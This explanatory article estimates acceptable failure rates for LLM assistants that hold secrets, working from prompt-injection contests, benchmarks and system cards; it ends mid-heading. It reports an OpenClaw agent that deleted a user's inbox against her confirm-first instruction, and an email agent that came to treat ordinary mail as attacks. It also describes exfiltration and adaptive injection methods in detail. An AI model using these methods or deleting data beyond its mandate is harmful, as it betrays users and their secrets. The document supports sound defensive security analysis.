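# Threat models and acceptable failure rates for LLM assistants with access to secrets

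## What the assistant holds, who attacks it and what a failure rate measures

A large language model (LLM) produces text by predicting what comes next. An LLM assistant is a program that uses one to carry out a user's requests, such as searching a mailbox, editing files, running commands or filling in web forms. Much of that work requires secrets. A secret is information whose disclosure gives someone else power or causes harm, such as a password, a client's file or an API key (a string of characters that gives a program access to a service). An assistant can leak a secret by mistake or because an outsider planted text that the model treats as an instruction. Developers have made both failures rarer but have not eliminated them, so anyone who gives an assistant a secret accepts some rate of failure.

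The acceptable failure rate depends on the secret. Suppose a developer uses the same coding assistant on two projects. In one, the assistant can read an API key for a translation service. The key has a spending cap of $20 a month, and the developer can revoke it in a minute. In the other, the assistant can read the key to a company's production systems, the live servers and databases that customers use. The same hostile web page reaches the model in both projects, and in both the model sends the key to the attacker one time in a thousand. If the translation key leaks, the developer loses $20 and has a few minutes of annoyance. If the production key leaks, the attacker may copy the customer database before anyone notices. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides on agent safety, states that "disclosure has no undo", and revoking the production key afterwards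 does not recall the copies.

In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the software developer Simon Willison recommends that any credential a coding agent can see should belong to a non-production account with a strict spending limit. This would in effect turn the second project into the first.

### How secrets reach the model

Conventional software keeps a secret in a dedicated store and releases it to a few trusted processes. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) contrasts this with an agent, where anything that enters the model's context (the text it uses to produce its next output) may also end up in the saved conversation, the record of tool calls, messages to other agents and the answer on the user's screen. Most of those places are built to retain and retrieve text, so a user who pastes a key into a chat window creates copies that are hard to trace.

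Secrets often reach an assistant without anyone pasting them. Developers keep keys in configuration files, which coding assistants read, and in environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to programs and that a single command can print. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) identifies two more routes in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. Credentials may be written into a skill's plain-language instructions, or a script may print them, which puts them in the context. Scanners that search source code for passwords do not cover these routes.

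A browser agent may not need a password, because the browser is already logged in. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, cites a warning from the security team at Brave, a browser company, that if a user has signed in to a bank or an email provider, asking the agent to summarise a Reddit post could be enough for an attacker to steal money or private data. OpenAI's Atlas browser offers a logged-out mode for its agent, which withholds those sessions unless the user approves them. Similarly, an assistant with permission to query a database may never see the database password, but an attacker who steers the assistant can still use its access. Security therefore depends on the assistant's reach, meaning everything it can read, change or send with its permissions.

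Some leaks involve no attack on the model. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected the computer's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords. NordLayer, which observed the case, sells security products, and a single case cannot show how often such leaks happen. Secrets can also leak through the company running the model. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that researchers at the security firm Dragos sent nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets to AI providers between July and November 2026. Data from at least three providers leaked. Thieves took a couple of hundred fake keys for Amazon's cloud service and tried some of them within hours. Those keys would have leaked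 even if the model had resisted every hostile web page, so an estimate of total risk has to include such routes separately.

### Why data can act as instructions

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker puts the text in content the assistant reads, such as an email or a web page, without interacting with the assistant directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) demonstrated the indirect form against Microsoft's Bing chat and argued that applications built on LLMs "blur the line between data and instructions".

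When a user asks for a summary of new mail, the program fetches the messages and joins them to the developer's instructions and the user's request in one long sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The model then predicts a continuation. If one of the emails contains a sentence phrased as a command, that sentence consists of the same kind of tokens as the user's request, and nothing in the sequence forces the model to treat it only as content. Training can teach a model to favour the user's request over commands in an email, and developers can mark which passages are data. Both methods make the model less likely to follow such a command, but neither rules it out. The same attack on the same model may fail on one attempt and succeed on another, so it makes sense to measure a failure rate.

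Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can completely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous because an LLM has no such separation to enforce, and there may never be a complete fix. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. He argues that designers should assess the damage as if the attacker could use the assistant's tools directly, and that if the system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after mitigation, it may be a poor use for an LLM.

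Indirect prompt injection is often confused with jailbreaking, but its victim is the user. In jailbreaking, the user tries to extract forbidden output from the model, which mainly embarrasses the vendor.

### The lethal trifecta

Some assistants can be confused but cannot leak a secret. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together make theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Without the first, the attacker has nothing to steal; without the second, they cannot reach the model; and without the third, they cannot get the data out.

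People tend to underestimate how many ways an assistant can send data out. It can do so by sending an email, but also by loading an image from a web address that contains the stolen text. Willison's notes include a case from July 2026 in which the researcher Ayush Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer from Anthropic's Claude chat. Anthropic had restricted the chat's web tool so that the model could not compose addresses, but the model could still follow links on pages it had fetched. Paul built a site on which the model's choice of links spelled out the information letter by letter. Anthropic has since removed the ability to follow such links.

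One product can also have all three capabilities. GitHub's connector for AI agents could read public issues filed by any stranger, read private repositories, and publish changes that the stranger could see.

The trifecta tests only for theft, so an assistant that passes it can still do harm. The Texas slides include an email that leads an agent to delete the user's files, which requires no outward channel. The slides' more general scheme traces a path from an untrusted source, through the model's context, where trusted and untrusted text meet, to a "sink". A sink is a shell, network connection or account through which the agent changes or discloses something.

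### Stating the threat

A threat model states what is protected, from whom, and by which routes it could be attacked, as well as what the attacker knows and what resources the attacker has. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a full threat model for a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The attacker controls a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email or a file, sees the whole conversation before writing the attack, knows the exact action to trigger, and can watch which tools the agent has used. The agent then responds in a single turn. Real attackers rarely see that much, and the paper describes its results as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. It does not study attacks that develop over several turns.

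Applying the exercise to the two keys shows that they differ in the attacks they attract as well as in the consequences of a leak. A key worth $20 attracts people who put the same hostile text on thousands of pages and collect whatever secrets it returns. A production key can be valuable enough for an attacker to work for weeks on one company, finding out which assistant it uses, testing drafts against a copy and sending variants until one works. The example above assumed the same attack on both projects, which in practice makes the second look safer than it is.

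Risk, measured as expected yearly loss, is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the loss given success. An attempt is a hostile input that reaches the assistant, so ordinary mail does not count. Loss given success is the damage after detection and recovery. With 1,000 attempts a year and a 0.1% chance of success, the owner should expect one success a year, which costs $20 if the secret is the translation key and perhaps $2 million if it is the production key. The owner can start calculating a tolerable success rate by dividing an acceptable yearly loss by the product of the number of attempts and the loss given success.

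A failure rate averaged across different harms conceals how often each one occurs. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, covers five attacker goals, from sending a harmless email to copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average attack success rate was 57%. A team could lower that average by blocking only the harmless emails, which would leave its users hardly any safer.

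### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is either the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal or the share of targets on which the attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts. A vendor and a critic could use these two measures to quote very different rates from the same data, and both would be accurate. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, participants succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model there, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%.

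The link between them is a short calculation. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 - p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 - p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^n

For p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. The expected number of successes is one, but some runs of a thousand contain two or three and others none. The same formula gives the chance over a year if n is the number of hostile inputs that arrive in that year, which is usually the quantity the owner knows least about.

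*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes published comparisons in which researchers ignored whether a rate was per response or per set of responses. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method of getting a chatbot to answer harmful requests and 31% for a rival method, but it took the best of 392 responses to each request for its own method and a single response for the rival. A method that works only 1% of the time per try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the gap is weak evidence of which method is better.

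The failure rate also depends on what counts as a successful attack. The competition generally required the agent to carry out the harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the action in only about 24% of the runs in which it carried it out. A stolen key harms its owner even if the assistant reports the theft, and counting every run in which the agent carried out the action raises the rate from the published 0.5% to roughly 2%.

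Scoring errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured success rate equals the true rate times the judge's detection rate, plus the share of attacks that fail times the judge's false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge catches every success but wrongly flags 1% of failures, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, and about 90% of the attacks it flags will be false alarms.

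The formula for repeated attempts also assumes that attempts are independent, which is a weakness. CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Applied to the 57% average, the formula predicts practically 100%, which overstates the danger. Some goals succeeded well above that average and others well below it, so an attacker who retries one of the harder goals has less than a 57% chance each time.

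A measured failure rate p can also badly understate the risk, because attackers learn. In the same project, red teamers (testers who play the attacker) wrote new attacks for the particular model and raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. That model dates from October 2024, so the rates themselves are out of date, but the increase suggests that any p measured with a fixed set of old attacks may be too low. Successful attacks can also be reused. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally broken, at least half worked again. The 0.5% is an average over mostly weak attacks, so an attacker who has found a good one can expect to succeed more often than that. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that tests have to keep changing as attackers do.

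Willison is stricter, writing that 99% is a failing grade in application security because an adversary will look for the 1% that gets through. He is right that a persistent attacker will probably succeed eventually. Whether a 1% failure rate is tolerable is a separate question, as his own advice about capped credentials suggests. If both keys were certain to leak once a year, the owner of the translation key would lose $20 and create a new one, but the owner of the production key should not have given it to the assistant.

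## A personal email assistant attacked 6,000 times

In February 2026 the developer Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to steal a secret from his email assistant. More than 2,000 people sent it over 6,000 emails, and nobody got the secret. The result puts an upper limit on how often attacks succeed, but only for attacks like these.

### The contest

Irarrázaval's assistant, Fiu, ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's files, accounts and online services. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as an agent that runs on the user's own computer and acts proactively. It came out in November 2025 and spread quickly. Fiu used Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Its job was to read and summarise incoming mail, but it could also read secrets.env, the kind of file where developers keep API keys and passwords.

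The contest page, HackMyClaw's *Get Your Claws On The Secrets* (2026), offered a prize to the first person who sent Irarrázaval the contents of that file. Participants could use any trick, language or encoding in the subject or body of an email, but they were not allowed to attack the server or flood the mailbox. They knew the model, the software, the name of the file and roughly what Fiu's instructions said, which is much more than a stranger would usually know about a hobbyist's assistant.

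Fiu was technically able to send email, and only an instruction prohibited it from doing so without its owner's approval. To get the file in a reply, an attacker therefore had to make the model break both that rule and the rule against revealing the file.

*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) includes the instructions, which ran to about fifteen lines. The first part put the file off limits and told the model never to quote or paraphrase it. The second part listed four things the model must never do because of an email: reveal credentials, change its own configuration files, run commands, or send data to outside addresses. In the Hacker News thread about the contest (2026), Irarrázaval explained that he had added no elaborate defences because he wanted to test the model's own resistance.

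The prize started at $100, according to the launch message quoted in Cryptoast's *Cet agent IA a résisté à plus de 6 000 tentatives*. The security company Corgea and an anonymous donor added $200 each, and on 26 February Abnormal AI, also a security company, added $500, bringing the total to $1,000. Irarrázaval had counted 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders by 20 February, three days into the contest, so most of the attacks arrived while the prize was $500 or less. The totals of more than 6,000 emails and more than 2,000 people come from his final account in June, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026).

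Senders posed as administrators, invented emergencies and audits, and wrote in several languages. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. In February Irarrázaval wrote that the obvious attacks failed immediately. Subtler ones, such as fake support tickets, also failed, but he thought they "got closer". He did not explain how he judged this. If some did come close, a better version of the same email might have worked.

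### What the failed attacks cost

The attackers never got the file, but they did disable the assistant. Google suspended the account after thousands of incoming emails and Fiu's rapid automated access to the mailbox triggered its fraud detection. Irarrázaval needed three days to get the account back. For someone who uses the address for work, three days without email could easily cost more than a leaked key with a $20 spending cap.

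He also paid the model's provider for every email that Fiu read. The bill was $200 after three days and more than $500 by the end, or about 8 cents per email. According to a closing notice quoted by Cryptoast, the contest had become too expensive to continue. Anyone can run up the owner's bill this way if an assistant reads every message, even if the model never obeys any instructions in them.

The attacks also made Fiu worse at its job. After a few hundred, it began skipping emails that looked like more prompt injection, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, Fiu wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. A commenter in the thread noted that it was now labelling almost all incoming mail as an attack, including messages it would probably have classed as friendly greetings earlier.

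An assistant that ignores all its mail will never leak anything, so a low leak rate means little unless the assistant still does its work. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection covering 19 models, measures both. Attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, compared with an average of 19.6% across models. However, the model's score for completing the user's task dropped from 75.0% to 52.6% when attacks were present. Irarrázaval published no comparable task-completion figure for Fiu, so it is unclear how much of its resistance came from neglecting ordinary mail.

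### What zero leaks in 6,000 attempts shows

The 6,000 failed attacks can rule out high success rates, which would probably have produced at least one leak, but the true rate could still be above zero. If one attack in 10,000 works, there is still a 55% chance that 6,000 independent attempts all fail.

Statisticians often draw the line at 5%. They look for the success rate at which a run with no successes would have only a 5% chance of happening, and treat anything higher as implausible. Since n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 - p)^n, the limit is the value of p that solves

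(1 - p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 - p) ≈ -3. When p is small, ln(1 - p) is almost exactly -p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For n = 6,000 it gives a 95% upper bound of 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 attempts.

The true rate may be far below the bound, but an owner planning for the worst rate that fits the evidence would use 0.05%. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak in 1,000 further attempts is 1 - (1 - 0.0005)^1,000, or about 39%. A less cautious method treats every possible success rate as equally likely before the contest and then updates on the 6,000 failures, which gives a 14% chance of at least one leak in the next 1,000 attempts. Either chance would be alarming if the file held the key to a company's customer database.

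Both calculations assume that the attempts were independent, but many were not. The person who sent 20 variations in four minutes was probably testing one idea, so if the first version failed, the others were likely to fail too. A more cautious calculation treats each sender as one attempt. None of the 2,000 people succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the chance that a person succeeds, with each person sending about three emails on average. If 1,000 more people tried at that rate, the chance of a leak would be 78%.

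| | After three days (February) | Final account (June) |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 4,000 | over 6,000 |
| Senders | 1,600 | over 2,000 |
| Leaks | 0 | 0 |
| Model costs | $200 | over $500 |
| 95% upper bound per email | 0.075% | 0.05% |
| 95% upper bound per sender | 0.19% | 0.15% |

Even the count of senders may overstate the number of independent tests, because different people may have tried the same well-known tricks. The emails that Fiu skipped hardly tested the model, and one participant suspected that Gmail's spam filter was catching most of the attacks before Fiu saw them. If Fiu had properly read only 1,000 hostile emails, the upper bound on the failure rate per email would be 0.3%, six times the headline figure.

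### Whether the bound holds for other attacks

The rule of three applies to a repeat of Irarrázaval's contest with the same kind of participants, but an assistant's owner wants to know what would happen with a different attacker, a different mailbox and perhaps a different model.

Fiu would reply to Irarrázaval's attackers only if an attack succeeded, so those whose emails failed learned nothing about why. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, participants saw the agent's response to each attempt and could revise the attack before submitting it. They made 271,588 attempts, or about 585 each, compared with three per person against Fiu. Irarrázaval would have liked Fiu to answer every email, and he considers an attack that develops over 20 exchanges more dangerous than 20 separate emails. In the thread, he defended Fiu's silence as realistic because he expects most owners to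 require approval before their assistant sends anything. That defence is reasonable for those owners, but an assistant that answers routine mail on its own would give an attacker the feedback his participants lacked.

The large number of attacks also helped the defence. Fiu checked its mail every hour at first and every three hours later. About 56 emails arrived per hour during the first three days, so a typical check would have picked up dozens of attacks at once. Irarrázaval noticed that when a batch began with obvious prompt injections, the model became more suspicious of everything that followed. A real attack would more likely arrive among ordinary emails. He then changed the setup so that Fiu read each email in a fresh context, but he did not report how many emails it read in each way. Even a fresh context would have contained a warning if it included the note in Fiu's memory about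 a security exercise.

Fiu's secret was also unusually easy to protect. The instructions named the file, and no honest correspondent had a reason to ask for it, so the model could follow a simple rule. In a real mailbox, the sensitive information is in the messages, and the assistant may have to forward some of them to the right people, so an attacker's request can look like ordinary work.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a system for attacking AI agents in simulated settings, includes tests of this kind on legal work. Of the indirect attacks, 12.5% succeeded against Opus 4.6 running on OpenClaw, the same combination as Fiu. If Irarrázaval's participants had succeeded at that rate, Fiu would almost certainly have leaked the file within the first hundred emails. The model and the software were the same, so the difference must come from the attacks, the tasks or the setup. One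 of the most effective attacks in the legal tests, which changed the recipient of a confidential email, worked 88.2% of the time against GPT-5.2 on OpenClaw.

A weaker model might well have lost the contest. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 specifically to resist prompt injection, and Irarrázaval suspects that smaller models would have done worse. The results in *INFUSE* support him, since 41.9% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026), a journalist ran OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, with a Qwen3 model stored on the device, and told it to summarise unread Gmail messages every five minutes. Many hobbyists would find this setup attractive because it is cheap and private, but the journalist managed to compromise the machine. A commenter in the Hacker News thread reported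 that Kimi K2.5 gave away secrets without any attack because it mixed up the people it was talking to.

The OpenClaw software does not explain Fiu's success either. Creative Collaboration's *Researchers tricked an OpenClaw AI agent into leaking AWS keys* (2026) reports a test in which the security company Varonis connected an OpenClaw agent to a Gmail inbox full of invented company data. A phishing email got the agent to hand over keys for Amazon's cloud service, database connection details and the records of 247 customers. The agent spotted malicious links but did not verify the identity of the person requesting the data.

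The participants' skill and motivation are harder to judge. A prize of $1,000 may attract curious programmers, but it gives a professional thief little reason to spend weeks on the problem. Testing against a specialist would help, although a few attempts are more useful for finding a weakness than for showing that there is none. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for breaking the safeguards of new models, made six attempts on a system belonging to Matthew Berman, who makes videos about AI. The shortcut 3/n is too rough for n = 6, but solving (1 - p)^6 = 0.05 gives p = 39%. A system that stopped all six attempts could still fail more than a third of the time against an attacker of that skill.

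### Irarrázaval's optimism and Willison's warning

Irarrázaval had expected prompt injection to be much easier than it was. In February he concluded that clear instructions and a capable model had "stopped basic attacks", but he left open what a sophisticated attacker with time and motivation could do. By June he called some of the attacks surprisingly sophisticated and wrote that he was less worried about prompt injection than before. He still would not trust an AI agent with arbitrary permissions.

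The contest supports his view that the combination worked, but it cannot show how much the instructions contributed, because he did not run a second Fiu without them. He saw the model refer to the instructions in its written reasoning, so they probably helped. The same fifteen lines of instructions might help much less with a model that follows instructions less reliably.

Willison (2026) also found the result surprising, and agrees that the AI companies' training appears to have made these attacks much harder. But he advises against deploying a production system in which prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts provide "no guarantees" that a more sophisticated approach would also fail.

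Willison's argument does not depend on the exact upper bound. Sixty thousand failed emails from the same kind of participants would lower the bound to 0.005%, but we would still learn little about a method that none of them had thought of. Whether this matters depends on whether the owner can recover from a leak. Irarrázaval's optimism is justified for a capped API key, but Willison's stricter standard is right for something like a friend's medical history.

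### Which personal uses the evidence supports

A hobbyist can reasonably use an assistant like Fiu to sort and summarise mail in a separate account if the model is about as resistant as Opus 4.6, the owner approves every outgoing message, and the assistant can reach only keys that are cheap to lose. If the account receives 10 hostile emails a year and each has a 0.05% chance of succeeding, the chance of a leak during the year is about 0.5%. At the 12.5% rate from the legal tests, it is 74%. But if the only key costs $20 to lose, the expected loss over the year is about $15 even at the higher rate, so the owner does not need to know which rate is right.

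The evidence is not strong enough to justify giving an assistant full access to someone's main mailbox. Banks, shops and cloud services send login codes and password-reset links there, and an attacker who gets the assistant to reveal one may be able to take over the account. Old messages may contain tax documents, contracts and things other people shared in confidence, which the owner cannot make private again after a leak. Irarrázaval's contest did not test either risk. The case for full access would be even weaker if the assistant used a cheaper model or could send replies unsupervised.

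The owner should also enforce the approval rule outside the model. Fiu obeyed its instruction not to send mail, but other assistants have ignored similar instructions even with no attacker present. In February 2026 Willison quoted an OpenClaw user who had told her assistant to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. If an assistant only needs to read mail, its owner should give it read-only access to the account.

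## One model in a terminal, a browser and a desktop

People use Claude Opus 4.6 in many settings besides Fiu's mailbox. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports prompt-injection tests in three of them: a coding environment, a web browser, and a desktop that the model operates through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. The attacks' success rates range from 0% to more than 80%, so an owner who relies on the wrong rate can badly misjudge the risk.

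### Claude Opus 4.6 on three surfaces

For the coding and desktop tests, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. Shade writes an injection and revises it based on the model's response, using search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Each scenario gives the model an ordinary task and gives Shade a harmful goal. Anthropic reports the success rate of a single attempt and the share of goals that Shade achieves at least once in 200 attempts.

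In the coding environment both rates were 0%, with or without extra safeguards. On the desktop, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and Shade achieved 78.6% of its goals within 200 attempts. With Anthropic's extra safeguards, mainly classifiers that look for injections and warn the model, the rates fell to 9.7% and 57.1%. All these figures are for the model with extended thinking, a mode where it writes out its reasoning before acting.

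The browser test used a different attacker and allowed fewer attempts, 10 in each of 389 scenarios. Without safeguards, 0.29% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 2.06% of scenarios. Anthropic counted only injections that the model viewed.

The attackers in the desktop and terminal tests were not equally strong, so the results don't show on their own that a desktop is far more dangerous. An earlier version of Shade had never succeeded on the desktop against the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, with extended thinking, so Anthropic worked with Gray Swan on a stronger one. Against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking off, the old version succeeded in 0.29% of single attempts and the new one in 20.0%. Anthropic does not report a similar upgrade for the coding test, so the 0% there may partly reflect a weaker attacker.

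The desktop figures may also be higher than the rates in ordinary use. Anthropic describes the scenarios as simplified, with injections the model could always discover, and expects lower rates in real deployments.

### Newer models and their safeguards

Later models did not match the 0% in coding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that Shade succeeded in 7.03% of its coding attempts against Opus 4.8, a successor to Opus 4.6, and broke 23 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic did not rerun Opus 4.6 in this comparison, so the increase may come from the model, the attacker or both.

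The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one did. All rows are for models with extended thinking.

| | Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Desktop: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Browser: 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03%; 23 | 7.14%; 7 | 31.5%; 81 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45%; 8 | 0.82%; 4 | 29.7%; 71 |
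| Sonnet 5 | 0.31%; 7 | 2.25%; 4 | 0.93%; 9 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56%; 13 | 0.54%; 1 | 3.70%; 11 |
| Opus 4.8 with safeguards | 2.09%; 15 | 5.11%; 8 | 0.08%; 1 |
| Opus 5 with safeguards | 0.18%; 4 | 0.25%; 1 | 0%; 0 |

A model's robustness on one surface is a poor guide to its robustness on another. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 are about equally robust in coding, but attacks in the browser succeeded about 30 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. Someone who chose Mythos 5 for a browser agent because of its coding score would have made a serious mistake.

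The effect of safeguards varies just as much. In the browser, they reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. On the desktop, they reduced it only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight. The safeguards differed between tests. The coding and desktop tests used probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test used auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions before they run.

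Anthropic's browser agent always runs with probes, but users can leave auto mode off. The card gives browser results with no safeguards and with auto mode, but none with probes alone. A user who leaves auto mode off therefore knows only that the rate for Opus 5 is probably between 0% and 3.70%.

With auto mode on, no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but this does not rule out successful attacks. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios that the same attackers could break within 10 attempts. Anthropic calls the test adaptive but also describes a curated set of attacks by professional red-teamers, and does not say whether the red-teamers could rework those attacks to get past auto mode.

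### The public competition and the Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic's lowest reported figure for Opus 5 without safeguards comes from another test, which grew out of the public competition described by Dziemian and colleagues. The competition offered $40,000 in prizes, and its results appeared in March 2026. It covered 41 scenarios: 18 in which the agent used tools such as a shop's order system, 15 in coding and 8 on a desktop. The harmful action was always related to the agent's task. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that its user missed it.

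Participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, a success rate of 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. The published rates for individual models are per attempt and range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

Gray Swan later built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios, working with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. It contains 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked against many models. Anthropic reports that single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%.

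The most robust model from another developer was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%. Anthropic, a competitor of both companies, took these measurements, and the conditions were not identical. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some. It also warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro's result directly with the rest, because participants had attacked that model while producing the attacks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came out after the card, and it is unsafe to assume that either matches its predecessor.

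### Why repeated attempts are not independent

If attempts were independent, a 0.2% chance of success per attempt would give an attacker about a 3.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts (1 - (1 - 0.002)^15). Anthropic measured 2.0%. Rounding explains some of the gap, since a true rate of 0.15% would imply 2.2%. The gap is much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, so independence would imply 38% within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

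A mix of easy and hard scenarios can produce this result. Suppose attacks on one of the 28 scenarios work 5.6% of the time and attacks on the other 27 never work. The average success rate per attempt is then 5.6% divided by 28, or 0.2%. With 15 attempts, the attacker has a 58% chance of breaking the easy scenario, so the average across all 28 is about 2.1%. This is close to what Anthropic measured, but the card does not break the benchmark down by scenario, and other mixtures would fit too.

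The independence formula goes wrong because it spreads the successes evenly. Breaking the same scenario a second time raises the success rate per attempt but does not add to the number of broken scenarios. If p_i is the success rate in scenario i, the share of scenarios broken within n attempts is the average of

1 - (1 - p_i)^n

over all scenarios. This can never exceed the result of putting the average rate into the formula, and it equals that result for n greater than one only if every scenario is equally hard.

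The desktop test of Opus 5 is an extreme case. Shade made 2,800 attempts, and 15 (0.54%) succeeded. The formula predicts that Shade would break about 66% of scenarios within 200 attempts, but Shade broke one of 14 (7%) because all 15 successes came in the same scenario.

The average success rate can be too low or too high for any one owner's assistant. In the scenario that Shade broke, attacks succeeded 15 times out of 200, or 7.5% of the time. At that rate, an owner whose assistant does similar work faces a 69% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, compared with 8% at the average rate. For the other 13 scenarios, the average is too high. The average is useful for estimating total successes across many varied users.

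### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

The Gray Swan benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, so it measures how well a model resists texts that someone wrote earlier, usually for another model. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters if the attacker can revise the attacks. The researchers, several of them at the AI search company Perplexity, collected web pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept the injections they found unchanged and rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy. Most of the 38,675 attacked pages therefore contain an injection that someone had really put on a website.

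The adaptive test used 1,024 tasks and seven models. Each agent first faced the original injection in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the tools, files and messages it needed. If the attack failed, one model analysed the agent's behaviour to work out why, and another rewrote the injection. The rewriter could change the injection's wording, format and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. This continued until the attack succeeded or reached 64 attempts.

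The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. Adaptive attacks succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%, but they were allowed up to 64 attempts per task instead of one. The extra attempts would have raised the success rate even if the attacker had learned nothing from earlier ones. For GPT-5.5, 64 independent attempts at the original rate would have broken about 27% of tasks, while the adaptive attacker broke 65.23%.

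The fixed test also ranked the models misleadingly. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate with the original injections, at 0.49%, while Claude Sonnet 5 was four times as vulnerable, at 2.05%. After adaptation, Sonnet 5 was the most robust of the seven at 30.66%, less than half the rate for GPT-5.5. Kimi K2, which had nearly matched GPT-5.5 at 0.59% with the original injections, became the most vulnerable.

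Chen and colleagues also put a detector in front of one of the weaker models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, but reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate within 64 attempts only from 93.55% to 84.18%. The reduction within eight attempts was larger, from 78.91% to 60.35%. With the detector, the agent completed 91.21% of its tasks on clean pages, down from 97.85%. Unlike Anthropic's auto mode, this detector did not block dangerous actions, so the result does not show how well auto mode would resist an adaptive attacker. It does suggest that an owner should not rely on a safeguard's score against fixed attacks.

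An attacker can often rent the same model, build a rough copy of the target and revise the attack there, so the owner may see only the final version. This matters because a real attacker may rarely get 64 attempts at the target itself with a full view of what the agent did. Irarrázaval's participants, for instance, sent about three emails each and got no replies. If half of the successful attacks work again when reused, in line with the reruns from the public competition, an attacker who prepared on a copy could succeed against Sonnet 5 on about 15% of tasks with the first page the agent reads. This rough estimate assumes that the attacker can guess the user's task.

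### The attacker's goal

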